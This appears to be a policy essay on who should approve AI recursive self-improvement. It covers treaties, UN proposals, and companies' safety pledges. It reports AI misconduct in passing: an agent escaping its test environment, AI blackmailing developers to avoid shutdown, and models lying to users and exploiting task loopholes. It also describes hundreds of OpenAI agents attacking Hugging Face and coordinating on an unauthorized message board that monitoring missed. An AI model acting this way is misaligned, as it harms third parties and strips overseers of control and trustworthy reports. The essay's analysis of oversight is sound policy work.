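Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want laboratories to agree on a series of limits and to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improve. The first would depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

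The proposed measure is perplexity, which Pachocki had suggested a week earlier (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. If the model gives probability pᵢ to each of the N words that actually come next, its perplexity is exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ). A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words. Developers can often forecast the score before a large run, so an approver could refuse the run in advance. But reinforcement learning can make a model a better researcher without making it better at predicting text, and a limit on perplexity would miss that improvement.

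Constantin notes that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. They write that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence, but they propose no body through which it would decide. They do have some evidence that restraint puts a laboratory at a disadvantage. OpenAI paused training and testing of its most capable models in September after an agent escaped its test environment, and they say the pause came "at a real competitive cost".

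### The Barbados summit and the one-year call

Governments have started to discuss international oversight but have not begun negotiating a requirement for an international body's consent. On 23 November 2026, the United Nations and Barbados held a special summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. *古特雷斯呼吁建立人工智能风险管理多边框架* ("Guterres calls for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks") (谭, 2026) reports that more than 250 representatives of governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society attended.

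At the summit, UN secretary-general António Guterres called for a global framework for managing AI risks. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports that he urged member states to develop it within a year and back it with independent, credible oversight. According to a UN News report carried by allAfrica (2026), he wants it to include shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, transparency requirements, independent evaluation of advanced models and help for countries that lack the means to take part. An overseer could do all of these things without having the power to refuse a company permission.

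The summit's declaration, the Bridgetown Call to Action on AI Safety for Humanity, mainly asks governments, companies and foundations to invest in AI capacity in the Global South. Participants also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control, as the Finnish and Norwegian leaders had proposed in September. Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, wanted buyers to be able to cut off a model in an emergency. This would help protect a country from a model it already uses, but it would not stop a foreign laboratory from training a new model.

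International interest in AI governance has grown. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) counts 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI at this year's UN General Assembly, compared with three in 2017. The first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance took place in Geneva in July, and the second will be in New York in May 2027, according to Johnson's *From AI to 'killer robots'*. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to work toward the one-year deadline.

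The American position is the larger obstacle. The United States rejected centralized global governance of AI in 2025. In September 2026, President Trump brought together technology executives, who signed an agreement on AI. The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes the agreement as focused mainly on self-regulation.

### How the smallpox committee approves experiments

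One international committee already reviews individual experiments because they could endanger everyone. After the World Health Assembly declared smallpox eradicated in 1980, countries destroyed their known stocks of variola, the virus that causes it, or moved them to two repositories, now at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in Atlanta and the Vector institute in Koltsovo, Russia. In 1999 the Assembly postponed destroying these stocks and asked the World Health Organization (WHO) to oversee any further research through an expert group, the Advisory Committee on Variola Virus Research.

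A scientist who wants to work with live virus at either repository must submit a proposal to the WHO. Scientific reviewers examine it, and the committee advises whether the work is essential for public health, such as testing a new drug or vaccine. The WHO can approve or reject the proposal. WHO teams inspect both repositories regularly. The committee's experts come from all the WHO's regions, and neither host state has a formal veto over their advice.

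International consent to AI self-improvement might look similar to this. The committee reviews a named experiment at a named site before it begins, and the applicant must show that the work is necessary. The reviewers are also separate from the laboratory that wants the result.

But the committee's authority depends on cooperation. The Assembly's resolutions on variola are recommendations, and the WHO could not force the repositories in Atlanta and Koltsovo to admit inspectors. In January 2025, the United States gave a year's notice that it was leaving the WHO, which puts the Atlanta repository in a country outside the organization. The committee also cannot review material that nobody has declared, such as the forgotten vials of variola that staff found in 2014 in a storage room at the National Institutes of Health near Washington.

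Smallpox is also an easier case than AI. The virus has little commercial value, and only two sites may hold it. Even so, new techniques have weakened the committee's control. Canadian researchers announced in 2017 that they had made horsepox, a related virus, from DNA ordered by mail. Horsepox was outside the committee's remit, but the work suggested that someone could make the smallpox virus without access to either site. Cheaper training methods would similarly weaken an international body's control over AI self-improvement.

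### The Seabed Authority and the American route around it

The International Seabed Authority in Jamaica has firmer legal powers over an activity with much more money at stake. Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, minerals on the seabed beyond national jurisdiction are the common heritage of mankind. A mining company needs a member state to sponsor it and take responsibility for supervising it. It also needs a contract with the Authority, so the sponsor's approval is not enough on its own.

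The Authority's Legal and Technical Commission, a group of experts, reviews the company's plan and makes a recommendation to a Council of 36 states. The Council includes groups for large consumers of the minerals, large investors in seabed mining, exporters of the minerals and developing countries. Most major decisions need a two-thirds majority of the Council and fail if a majority of any of these groups opposes them, so a few states with a shared interest can block a decision but no single state can.

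If the Commission recommends approving a plan, the Council can reject it only by a two-thirds vote that includes a majority in every group. If the Council does nothing, the plan is normally approved after 60 days. The drafters wanted to protect investors from political obstruction. For AI self-improvement, the same default would let a dangerous project proceed if the Council could not agree to stop it.

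If a contractor seriously breaks the rules, the Authority can fine it or suspend or terminate its contract. But the United States never joined the convention, and a 1980 US law allows it to license American companies to mine in international waters. The Trump administration is using that law to bypass the Authority. *US Administration Targets Deepsea Mining Permits* (Edstrom, 2026) reported in September that officials planned to begin issuing permits within months to secure critical raw materials. *A Vancouver Company's Role in the Race to Mine the Seabed* (James, 2026), an opinion article, criticizes this route for letting companies avoid UN protections.

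The test case is The Metals Company, a Canadian business that applied through its American subsidiary. Another subsidiary had obtained an exploration contract from the Authority in 2011, sponsored by the Pacific state of Nauru. Conservation groups sued on 30 September after the American regulator, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), certified an exploration application. Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) says that NOAA had not published any of the relevant materials. As of the latest update, on 9 November, the company expected NOAA to decide by mid-December on both an exploration licence and a commercial recovery permit, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026).

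A company that dislikes an international approver can look for a powerful state outside the system. This would be a greater problem for AI, because the United States hosts many of the leading developers. An international body without American membership would have no authority over most of the important decisions.

| Design | Who decides, and how | Who can veto | What it can refuse | What follows a breach |
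|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | The United States and China, by consensus | Either country | Medium-sized training runs and restricted research; larger runs are banned | Monitoring, loss of chips, sanctions or force |
| ControlAI's regulators | A national board; no voting rule | Not specified | Three kinds of licence; AI improving AI is banned | Loss of licences and models; prosecution |
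| Altman and Pachocki's organization | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified, though it would help to coordinate a slowdown | Not specified |
| OpenAI's shared limits | Laboratories agree on limits; no body named | Not specified | Passing a limit without adequate safeguards | Not specified |
| Smallpox committee | The WHO, on expert advice | No state | Experiments with live variola virus | No penalties of its own |
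| Seabed Authority | A Council of 36 states, by special majorities | No single state | Mining contracts | Fines, suspension or termination |

### Deadlock and the great-power veto

An international body might be unable to agree on anything. How much this matters depends on whether a training run can start without agreement. Under the draft treaty it cannot, because both countries must sign. A company would lose time and money, but the world would be no less safe than before the company applied.

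Deadlock would do more harm when the rules need tightening. The director-general could lower the computing limits immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless both Council members agreed to keep it. If they disagreed, the old limits would return even though better methods had made them too high. The drafters could solve this by making emergency restrictions last until the Council voted to lift them.

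A veto is useful when it lets the United States or China stop the other's dangerous project, but much less useful when it lets either country block action against itself. The draft requires consensus both to inspect a suspected secret site and to find that a country has broken the treaty, so the United States could block an inspection in Nevada and China could block one in Xinjiang. Excluding the accused country from both votes could fix this, but the two governments might then refuse to join. Scher and his co-authors instead rely on each side's intelligence agencies, which would receive everything the technical body learned.

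If only the United States and China held vetoes, other countries would be protected only when the two disagreed. If they agreed to let each other's leading companies automate their research, no other government could veto the deal. A larger council could prevent such a deal, though every additional veto would make agreement harder.

### Trade secrets, military secrets and delay

Inspectors who examine training code could take its ideas back to their own countries. Under the draft treaty, they could work on site under supervision, with a log of what they read, but could not remove data or storage devices. Sensitive sites such as military data centres could have more automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors. The United States and the Soviet Union accepted similar exposure in a 1991 nuclear treaty, under which they shared almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights.

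These protections might be adequate for a treaty that halts frontier development, because inspectors would mostly see modest training runs using approved techniques. They would be much less reassuring if the body licensed self-improvement at the frontier. Inspectors would then need to understand a laboratory's newest and most valuable methods, and the protections could not stop them from remembering what they learned. Neutral reviewers could reduce the risk of leaks, but rival governments might not trust findings their own experts had not checked.

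International bodies are also slow. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated on and off for nine years before signing that missile treaty. Scher and his co-authors propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures and adding the restrictions in stages. This would let governments act sooner, but no one could refuse a project during the plan's early stages.

Once the body existed, individual reviews could be quick. The draft sets deadlines for complaints in hours and days, and it would require a government to admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours. Delay would mainly affect permission to start or expand a project. A wait of a few weeks is acceptable when the project could endanger everyone, provided that rivals have to wait too.

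### Enforcement against a powerful state

A treaty cannot physically prevent a great power from breaking it. Scher and his co-authors acknowledge that sanctions did not stop North Korea from pursuing nuclear weapons after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Their draft would make leaving harder by requiring a country to give twelve months' notice and either disable its large chip clusters or place them under the Council's control. They mention stronger options they left out, such as chips that stop working unless several countries keep renewing their permission.

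The threat of force might deter a small state, but a strike on an American or Chinese data centre could start a nuclear war. The more credible penalty for either country is that the other would resume its own programme. That threat could sustain the agreement as long as both governments fear uncontrolled AI more than losing the lead. If either changes its mind, the inspections would at best give the other some warning.

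AI offers more leverage than seabed mining. Frontier developers need advanced chips, and only a few companies in a few countries can make the chips and the machines that produce them. Those countries could refuse to supply a developer that lacked international consent. Developers also want customers abroad. In a video message to the Bridgetown summit, Macron proposed making agreement to the Paris Call's principles a condition of market access. allAfrica reports that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call by then. Both kinds of pressure would work slowly, and a laboratory that already had enough chips and used its model only for its own research could withstand them for some time.

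### The danger of a single gatekeeper

A body that decides who may build the most powerful AI would be powerful. If a government or company captured it, developers would have no other authority to turn to, and one mistaken approval would endanger every country. The body might also refuse to approve useful work for years. The draft treaty would restrict what researchers may study and share, and its authors admit that governments could abuse the monitoring of researchers and data centres.

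They reply that the present course concentrates power even more. They think that if a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, control might rest with one to ten people. This is a strong argument against leaving the decision to developers, but a weaker one against national licensing, because several regulators would be harder to capture than one council.

Governments can reduce the danger by requiring a project to have both a licence from its own country and the consent of the international body. A captured international body could still block a good project, but it could not force a country to host a bad one. The body would also hold less power if it could only approve or refuse projects and had no models, chips or laboratory of its own. ControlAI's jointly run laboratory would not meet that condition, because it would give the treaty's institutions an AI project of their own to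 protect.

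## The case that no one may authorize it yet

Requiring both a national licence and international consent limits the harm that one captured body can do, but it doesn't help if neither body can tell whether a project is safe. Scher and colleagues write that nobody knows how to align advanced AI with human values, "including regulators or an international standards body". If they are right, it is too early to choose an approver, because even the best-designed authority would be no more able than a chief executive to judge whether a project is safe.

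People who hold this view argue that engineers cannot yet understand or directly set a model's goals. An automatic training process sets the billions of numbers that determine a model's behaviour, and engineers cannot read its goals from those numbers or change its goals by adjusting them by hand. They add that developers have not solved easier problems either. Users can still persuade models to ignore their safeguards, and models exploit loopholes in their tasks and lie to users despite their developers' efforts. No one can reliably predict when a model will gain a dangerous ability. Anyone approving recursive self-improvement would have to judge several generations of models that do not exist yet, using methods that work poorly on the current one.

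The argument is weaker for small steps. A regulator may be able to tell that ten supervised agents can safely tune a small model for a week, even if it cannot tell whether a thousand agents should design their own successor.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that RSI "must be pursued very carefully, if at all". The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from technology, quotes him in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026). The institute's president, Anthony Aguirre, wants Anthropic to stop its drive for RSI immediately and push for a law that makes its competitors stop too.

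### Three calls to wait

The most widely signed call to wait is the Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be built safely and kept under control, and the public strongly supports building it. It defines superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The number of signatories later reached 71,390, including 5,000 people who had signed the same petition through the campaign group Ekō. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* lists five Nobel laureates among them, along with religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right.

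The Statement's prohibition applies to a result rather than to methods such as self-improvement, so a laboratory could automate all of its research and maintain that it only wanted a better coding assistant. Scher and his co-authors present their treaty as one way to carry out such a prohibition. The treaty would address this problem by halting progress before AI can automate AI research.

On 7 September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, told the Human Rights Council in Geneva that AI which escapes its testing environment, or blackmails developers to avoid being turned off, "is AI that is too powerful". According to *Advanced AI could pose an "existential" threat, warns rights chief* (Raja, 2026), he asked the countries that host AI to agree on red lines and promised to write to the companies.

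His open letter followed on 14 September. *We must pressure AI companies* (Brakel, 2026), a statement by the Future of Life Institute's policy director, describes Türk as urging countries to press companies to limit RSI immediately, until researchers have done the work to make it safe. According to Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid 'existential risks'* (2026), Türk also wrote that no company should decide by itself which risks the world must accept, and that no country can govern the technology alone. He therefore considered neither the developer nor a single national regulator sufficient on its own. The New Indian Express' *UN calls for 'urgent action' to rein in AI* (2026) quotes him asking states and companies to act through multilateral forums. He has no power to make them do so, and The Next Web's *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*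 (2026) notes that the Human Rights Council cannot bind states either.

On 3 September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would permanently ban developing or deploying superintelligence. It would also pause "advanced AI development" until a new federal agency was running and had established rules and a process for reviewing models, according to Sanders' office (*Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). People who violated the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

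*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of the bill by Sanders and Casar, defines superintelligence much more broadly than the Statement does. A system would qualify if it matched human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, if someone could easily modify it to do so, or if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI released Astra on the day of the announcement, and that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the model might be powerful enough to count as artificial general intelligence. If a court agreed with Brockman, the permanent ban could cover a model already in use, and the new agency would have to supervise its destruction.

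Unlike Khanna's proposal, the summary has no specific rule on self-improvement. The pause would presumably stop a laboratory from automating its research. After the pause, the permanent ban would apply only if the laboratory was developing something that met the definition of superintelligence.

### Who would lift the ban

Every temporary ban needs someone to declare that the condition for lifting it has been met. The table includes an earlier bill from Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, announced in March 2026, which would halt construction of AI data centres.

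| Proposal | What would end the ban | Who would decide |
|---|---|---|
| *Statement on Superintelligence* | Scientific consensus on safety, and public buy-in | No one named |
| Türk's appeal | Research that makes RSI safe | No one named |
| Sanders–Casar pause | A working agency with rules and model reviews | In practice, the agency |
| Sanders–Casar permanent ban | No condition | Congress, by repealing the law |
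| Data centre moratorium | A new law that expressly ends it | Congress |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Progress in alignment research, among other possible conditions | The United States and China, by consensus |

Someone would have to judge whether the Statement's two conditions had been met. For scientific consensus, they would have to choose which scientists count, how many dissenters are too many and whether a survey is enough. Public buy-in looks easier to measure. Zvi Mowshowitz's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now* cites polling by the institute in which 64% agreed with the Statement's position and 5% supported the status quo. But a poll in one country would not show that people elsewhere accept the risk, and the result may change with the wording. If no one else were given the job, the government of the country hosting the laboratory would probably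 judge both conditions.

Türk's condition could leave the decision with the developer. A company that voluntarily limited RSI would also judge when the research was good enough to resume, much as OpenAI would under its own Critical threshold. Türk has called for independent verification, so he would probably not accept the company's word, but a verifier would first need a standard for "safe".

The condition for ending the Sanders–Casar pause is easier to check, because it depends on an institution and its rules. The agency could end the pause by publishing its rules and starting its reviews, without anyone having to find that advanced AI was safe. It would then act as a licensing regulator. A board of experts would advise it, but scientists' consent would not be required. The president could normally dismiss the agency's head, since the agency would be at cabinet level.

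The permanent ban would also give the agency some discretion. Only Congress could repeal it, but the agency would have to decide which systems met the definition. If the agency found that a new model fell just short, that would amount to permission to continue.

The data centre bill is the clearest about who decides. Its moratorium would last until Congress passed a law that "expressly terminates the moratorium", according to the Washington Examiner's *Bernie Sanders and AOC announce bill placing moratorium on AI data centers*. A draft of the bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes the Statement on Superintelligence, so at least one group of legislators has adapted the Statement's "not lifted before" wording into a rule that names a decision-maker. Congress is elected and votes in public, but it could end the moratorium for economic reasons while scientists still disagreed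 about safety.

Scher and his co-authors suggest stricter conditions for ending their halt, which they think could last for decades. These include an alignment research field with a years-long record of solving its problems, a consensus that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse, and a globally monitored development project. They leave the details open. Because the Executive Council they propose acts by consensus, either the United States or China could prolong the halt alone. They admit that leaders might one day fear a secret project more than the end of the agreement and build superintelligence themselves, which would end the halt without anyone finding that its conditions had been met.

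Wrongly lifting a moratorium is more dangerous than wrongly approving one project, because it frees every laboratory at once unless case-by-case reviews replace the ban. Who may lift a moratorium therefore matters at least as much as who may grant licenses, though the work remains forbidden while governments argue about that choice.

### What AI researchers think

The Future of Life Institute writes that "experts agree" the rapid pursuit of RSI will create systems people cannot control. The best evidence of what experts think is more mixed. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) draws on interviews conducted in August and September 2025 with the 25 researchers who accepted, out of 182 invited. Seven worked at frontier AI companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. The other five worked elsewhere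 in industry or at non-profits.

Twenty of the 25 participants identified automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. In 18 interviews, participants worried that it would amplify all the other risks, and in 17 that AI development would outpace people's ability to understand or control it. Only two participants clearly dismissed the idea that AI systems could improve themselves recursively. But in 16 interviews, participants expressed doubts about explosive growth because of limits such as computing power and data.

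The participants disagreed over whether governments or developers should set red lines, and even supporters of red lines saw three problems. First, as with licensing, a precise threshold gradually stops matching the danger it stands for. Second, a researcher at a frontier company expected it to be "a nightmare" to verify that people were following the rules, and some participants thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or unjustifiable surveillance. Third, the timing is difficult, because a line could block useful work if drawn too early and would be useless if drawn too late.

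Almost all the participants favoured transparency measures, such as mandatory reports on how far companies have automated their research. Five clearly preferred these to fixed thresholds, often without being asked. A government would learn from the reports what a company was doing, but the company would still decide whether to do it. So researchers who share the campaigners' fears may still prefer, for now, to leave approval with the developer.

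Field and colleagues did not choose their participants at random, and ten came through professional contacts or other participants' recommendations. The first author devised the categories alone, and Claude sorted the participants' positions for the charts. The study is good evidence of the reasons researchers give, but much weaker evidence of how common each view is. It also predates a year of rapid automation. Drawing the line too late now looks more dangerous than drawing it too early, because Anthropic has since told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of AI-driven acceleration.

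The interviews also suggest that the scientific consensus the Statement calls for would be hard to establish. Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. The people closest to the technology work for companies that want to proceed, and many independent scientists doubt that the feared intelligence explosion will happen.

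### Whether anyone can define the line

A ban on recursive self-improvement (RSI) needs a definition that developers, regulators and courts can apply. Fortune's *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that some leading companies use the term for any AI contribution to improving a model, and others only for fully autonomous improvement. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, notes in the article that people have for years used one generation of models to help write the code for the next. A ban based on the broad definition would therefore outlaw ordinary engineering, while a company could avoid one based on the narrow definition by keeping one engineer in the process.

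One reply is to start from the thresholds companies have already set for themselves, as AI Safety Connect and its partners propose. Those thresholds differ, but they show that developers think they can recognize some version of the line. Scher and his co-authors rely less on a definition of RSI because their treaty caps computing power, though the cap would stop some harmless work. One former frontier-company researcher in the interview study described red lines as "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy", which is a fair defence of a crude rule when nobody trusts a more flexible one. The treaty also limits research directly, and those limits would still need a definition of RSI.

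### Rivals that continue, and safety research that uses AI

The most common objection to a ban is that it lets whoever ignores it take the lead. Suppose one country's laboratories are six months ahead and the country pauses for two years. A rival that keeps working at the same pace will catch up after six months and be eighteen months ahead when the pause ends. This is a serious problem for the Sanders–Casar pause. The bill would direct the United States to seek international agreements and use export controls, but as its sponsors describe it, the pause would not wait for other countries to join.

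Supporters reply that the ban should cover the rivals too. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew other countries and companies were also pausing, according to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*. A month later Amodei said he was "absolutely in favor of trying" to slow down if other countries did. These offers mean little until someone can check that the others have stopped, so Brakel wants governments to invest now in technology that can verify how AI chips are used.

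A professor from China told Field and colleagues that Chinese AI companies mainly wanted to make money from applications, and that people there thought an intelligence explosion was years away. Field and his co-authors call their international evidence speculative. If the professor was right, Chinese companies may have been less eager to race than American opponents of a pause assume. But their government would also have had less reason to sign a treaty against a danger that few people in China took seriously.

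Another objection is that a ban could block the research needed to lift it. Developers hope to use AI to solve the alignment problem, and Anthropic's experiment with weak supervisors is somewhat encouraging, though people set and scored the agents' task. Scher and his co-authors accept that automated alignment research might work if companies were much more cautious than they are now, but they call relying on it "an irresponsible gamble". Early systems may not be able to solve the hard problems, and systems that can may already be too dangerous to trust.

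Scher and his co-authors would let people keep using current AI systems, and a ban could also exempt safety research. But the same research often makes AI both safer and more capable. A method that helps a weak model supervise a stronger one could make the stronger model safer and also help a company train its next model. Testing whether RSI is safe might even require small experiments in which systems improve themselves. A moratorium with a research exemption would therefore need someone to decide, from its first day, which experiments could go ahead.

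## Conflicts of interest when a developer approves its own work

Unless a law or treaty assigns the decision to someone else, an employee of an AI company decides which of its self-improvement experiments may go ahead. Critics see a conflict of interest because the company gains from approving an experiment but would bear only a small part of the harm if approval were a mistake. The company also controls most of the evidence about the decision and can change its own rule when that rule would block an experiment.

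The argument holds even if everyone involved is honest. A judge withdraws from a relative's case because even a fair-minded person may weigh evidence differently when they have something at stake, and because others could not tell whether the judge had done so.

### What the company gains and what it could lose

Suppose a company worth $1 trillion is considering a project with a 1% chance of causing $100 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 trillion. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is 1% of $1 trillion, or $10 billion. Any expected profit above $10 billion makes the project worthwhile for its shareholders.

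A developer also keeps only part of the benefit it creates. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators had captured about 2% of the social value of their innovations since 1948. A company that ignored most of the harm and most of the good it did to others could be too cautious as easily as too bold. This argument is weaker for AI self-improvement, because waiting a year usually postpones the benefits by a year, while a catastrophe could be permanent. Executives also have a personal reason to be careful, since a disaster that killed everyone would kill them too. That reason is weaker if they believe a competitor would run the same risk anyway.

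Anthropic's financial incentive to proceed with self-improvement grew in 2026, when it sold shares to the public. The company raised a record $81.3 billion from the offering and $26 billion more from a private placement, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). It had warned those investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) interprets the prospectus as making recursive self-improvement the core business plan and warning that Anthropic will lose to its rivals without it. The same post puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion and its third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion. At that rate, the commitments equal about twelve years of revenue, so Anthropic needs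 to grow quickly, and a long pause in its research would be very expensive.

Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80% of their wealth, which reduces their personal stake but not the company's need to cover its costs. When the shares began trading on 19 November, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had been obsessed with safety from the start. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, suggests a harder test: whether the people with authority to pause a release could still use that authority after the company missed a revenue target. Anthropic has not been public long enough for anyone to know.

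### OpenAI's board in November 2023

OpenAI's directors learned in 2023 how hard it can be to overrule a chief executive. On 17 November, the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. On paper, the board was an ideal check on him because it owed its duty to the non-profit's mission rather than to investors.

Within days of Altman's removal, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to follow him to Microsoft, the company's largest investor. Many had expected to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board.

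The directors had the legal power to act, but the company could not run without its staff, who had a financial interest in seeing the decision reversed. The employees may also have signed out of loyalty, or out of anger at a board that explained very little. The dispute was also not a clean test of a safety veto. The law firm WilmerHale, which investigated for OpenAI, concluded in 2024 that a breakdown in trust had caused the dismissal, rather than concerns about product safety or the pace of development.

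The crisis is better evidence about who controls the information a board receives. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter and that Altman had repeatedly given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. OpenAI's new chair, Bret Taylor, responded by citing WilmerHale's findings. Even on the company's account, the directors did not trust what management told them, and they had few other sources of information.

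### Anthropic rewrites its pledge

Anthropic's first safety policy, from September 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with two sets of safeguards. A few apply whatever competitors do. Anthropic recommends the more demanding ones to the whole industry and will adopt them itself if other companies do or if it has a clear lead.

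Williams and Freund describe this as a reversal. Anthropic used to start with strong safeguards that it could lower if competitors had weaker ones, and it now starts with weaker safeguards that it raises if competitors do the same. The old pledge was also less firm than it looked. The 2023 version allowed an exception only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe, but a later version let Anthropic relax its safeguards if any competitor was about to pass one of its thresholds without equivalent protections.

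Anthropic gave two reasons for the change. The first was that if it slowed down alone, less careful developers would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research. The second was that it had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so would have triggered very costly safeguards or even a pause.

In giving that second reason, Anthropic conceded much of the critics' argument. It recognized that a company is less likely to reach an unwelcome finding if the finding has harmful consequences for the company, so it reduced those consequences. This should make its risk assessments more honest, but also less likely to stop anything.

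Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, then decided that an honest statement of limits was better than a promise the company would not keep. They had already thought a pause unlikely. Their conclusion is reasonable for a company that cannot make its competitors stop. But Anthropic could make the change without outside consent, just as the old rule was becoming burdensome. OpenAI was likewise rewriting its framework in August as its models approached the critical thresholds. Williams and Freund add that if competition is the real obstacle, Anthropic must, by its own logic, push harder for regulation.

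### What OpenAI's monitoring missed in July

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face tested whether a developer knows what its own systems are doing. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. A regulator who examined only products would not have seen it.

Outside investigators found that roughly 700 OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days, although early accounts had blamed only one or two (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board that nobody at OpenAI had authorized. Because of gaps in its monitoring, OpenAI did not fully know what was happening in its own experiment while it was running.

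OpenAI then did more than the law required. It halted work, extended its monitoring, hired the security company CrowdStrike to check its findings, and let in investigators from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Three of the investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. METR (2026) focused on one week of events and mostly left out earlier incidents during training and the later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions, apart from exceptions marked in the text.

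OpenAI's openness is evidence that developers don't always hide bad news. But the company decided whether to admit investigators, and Forlini (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that it had still not disclosed some matters when both reports came out on 26 August. Some critics wanted investigators with the access and editorial independence that officials have when they investigate a plane crash.

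### METR's assessment of Anthropic's research speed

The fullest test of who controls the evidence was METR's November study of how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. Between 12 August and 29 October, METR's staff examined benchmark scores for unreleased models, data on training and staffing, and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They did not try the unreleased models themselves.

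Most of the team concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. In METR's principal analysis, the score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). A slow period before late 2025 may also make the later rise look steeper than it was.

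METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance, though it thought other factors had mattered more in late 2025.

A doubling of overall progress would mean that AI helps individual researchers far more than twofold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) derives this from a simple model. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study. Progress comes from both better algorithms and larger training runs, so algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast for overall progress to double. Research on algorithms needs both labour, L, and computing power for experiments, C. If the two matter equally, output is proportional to √(L × C). With C unchanged, a g-fold increase in output requires g² times the labour,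 so doubling overall progress would require four to nine times the labour. Cotra guesses that the current figure is about ten, because researchers have already used up the easier ideas. Anthropic's staff put it at about 12 in informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence.

Readers cannot check most of the reasoning behind the conclusions in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it aimed to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could report that a redaction mattered, but not what had been redacted.

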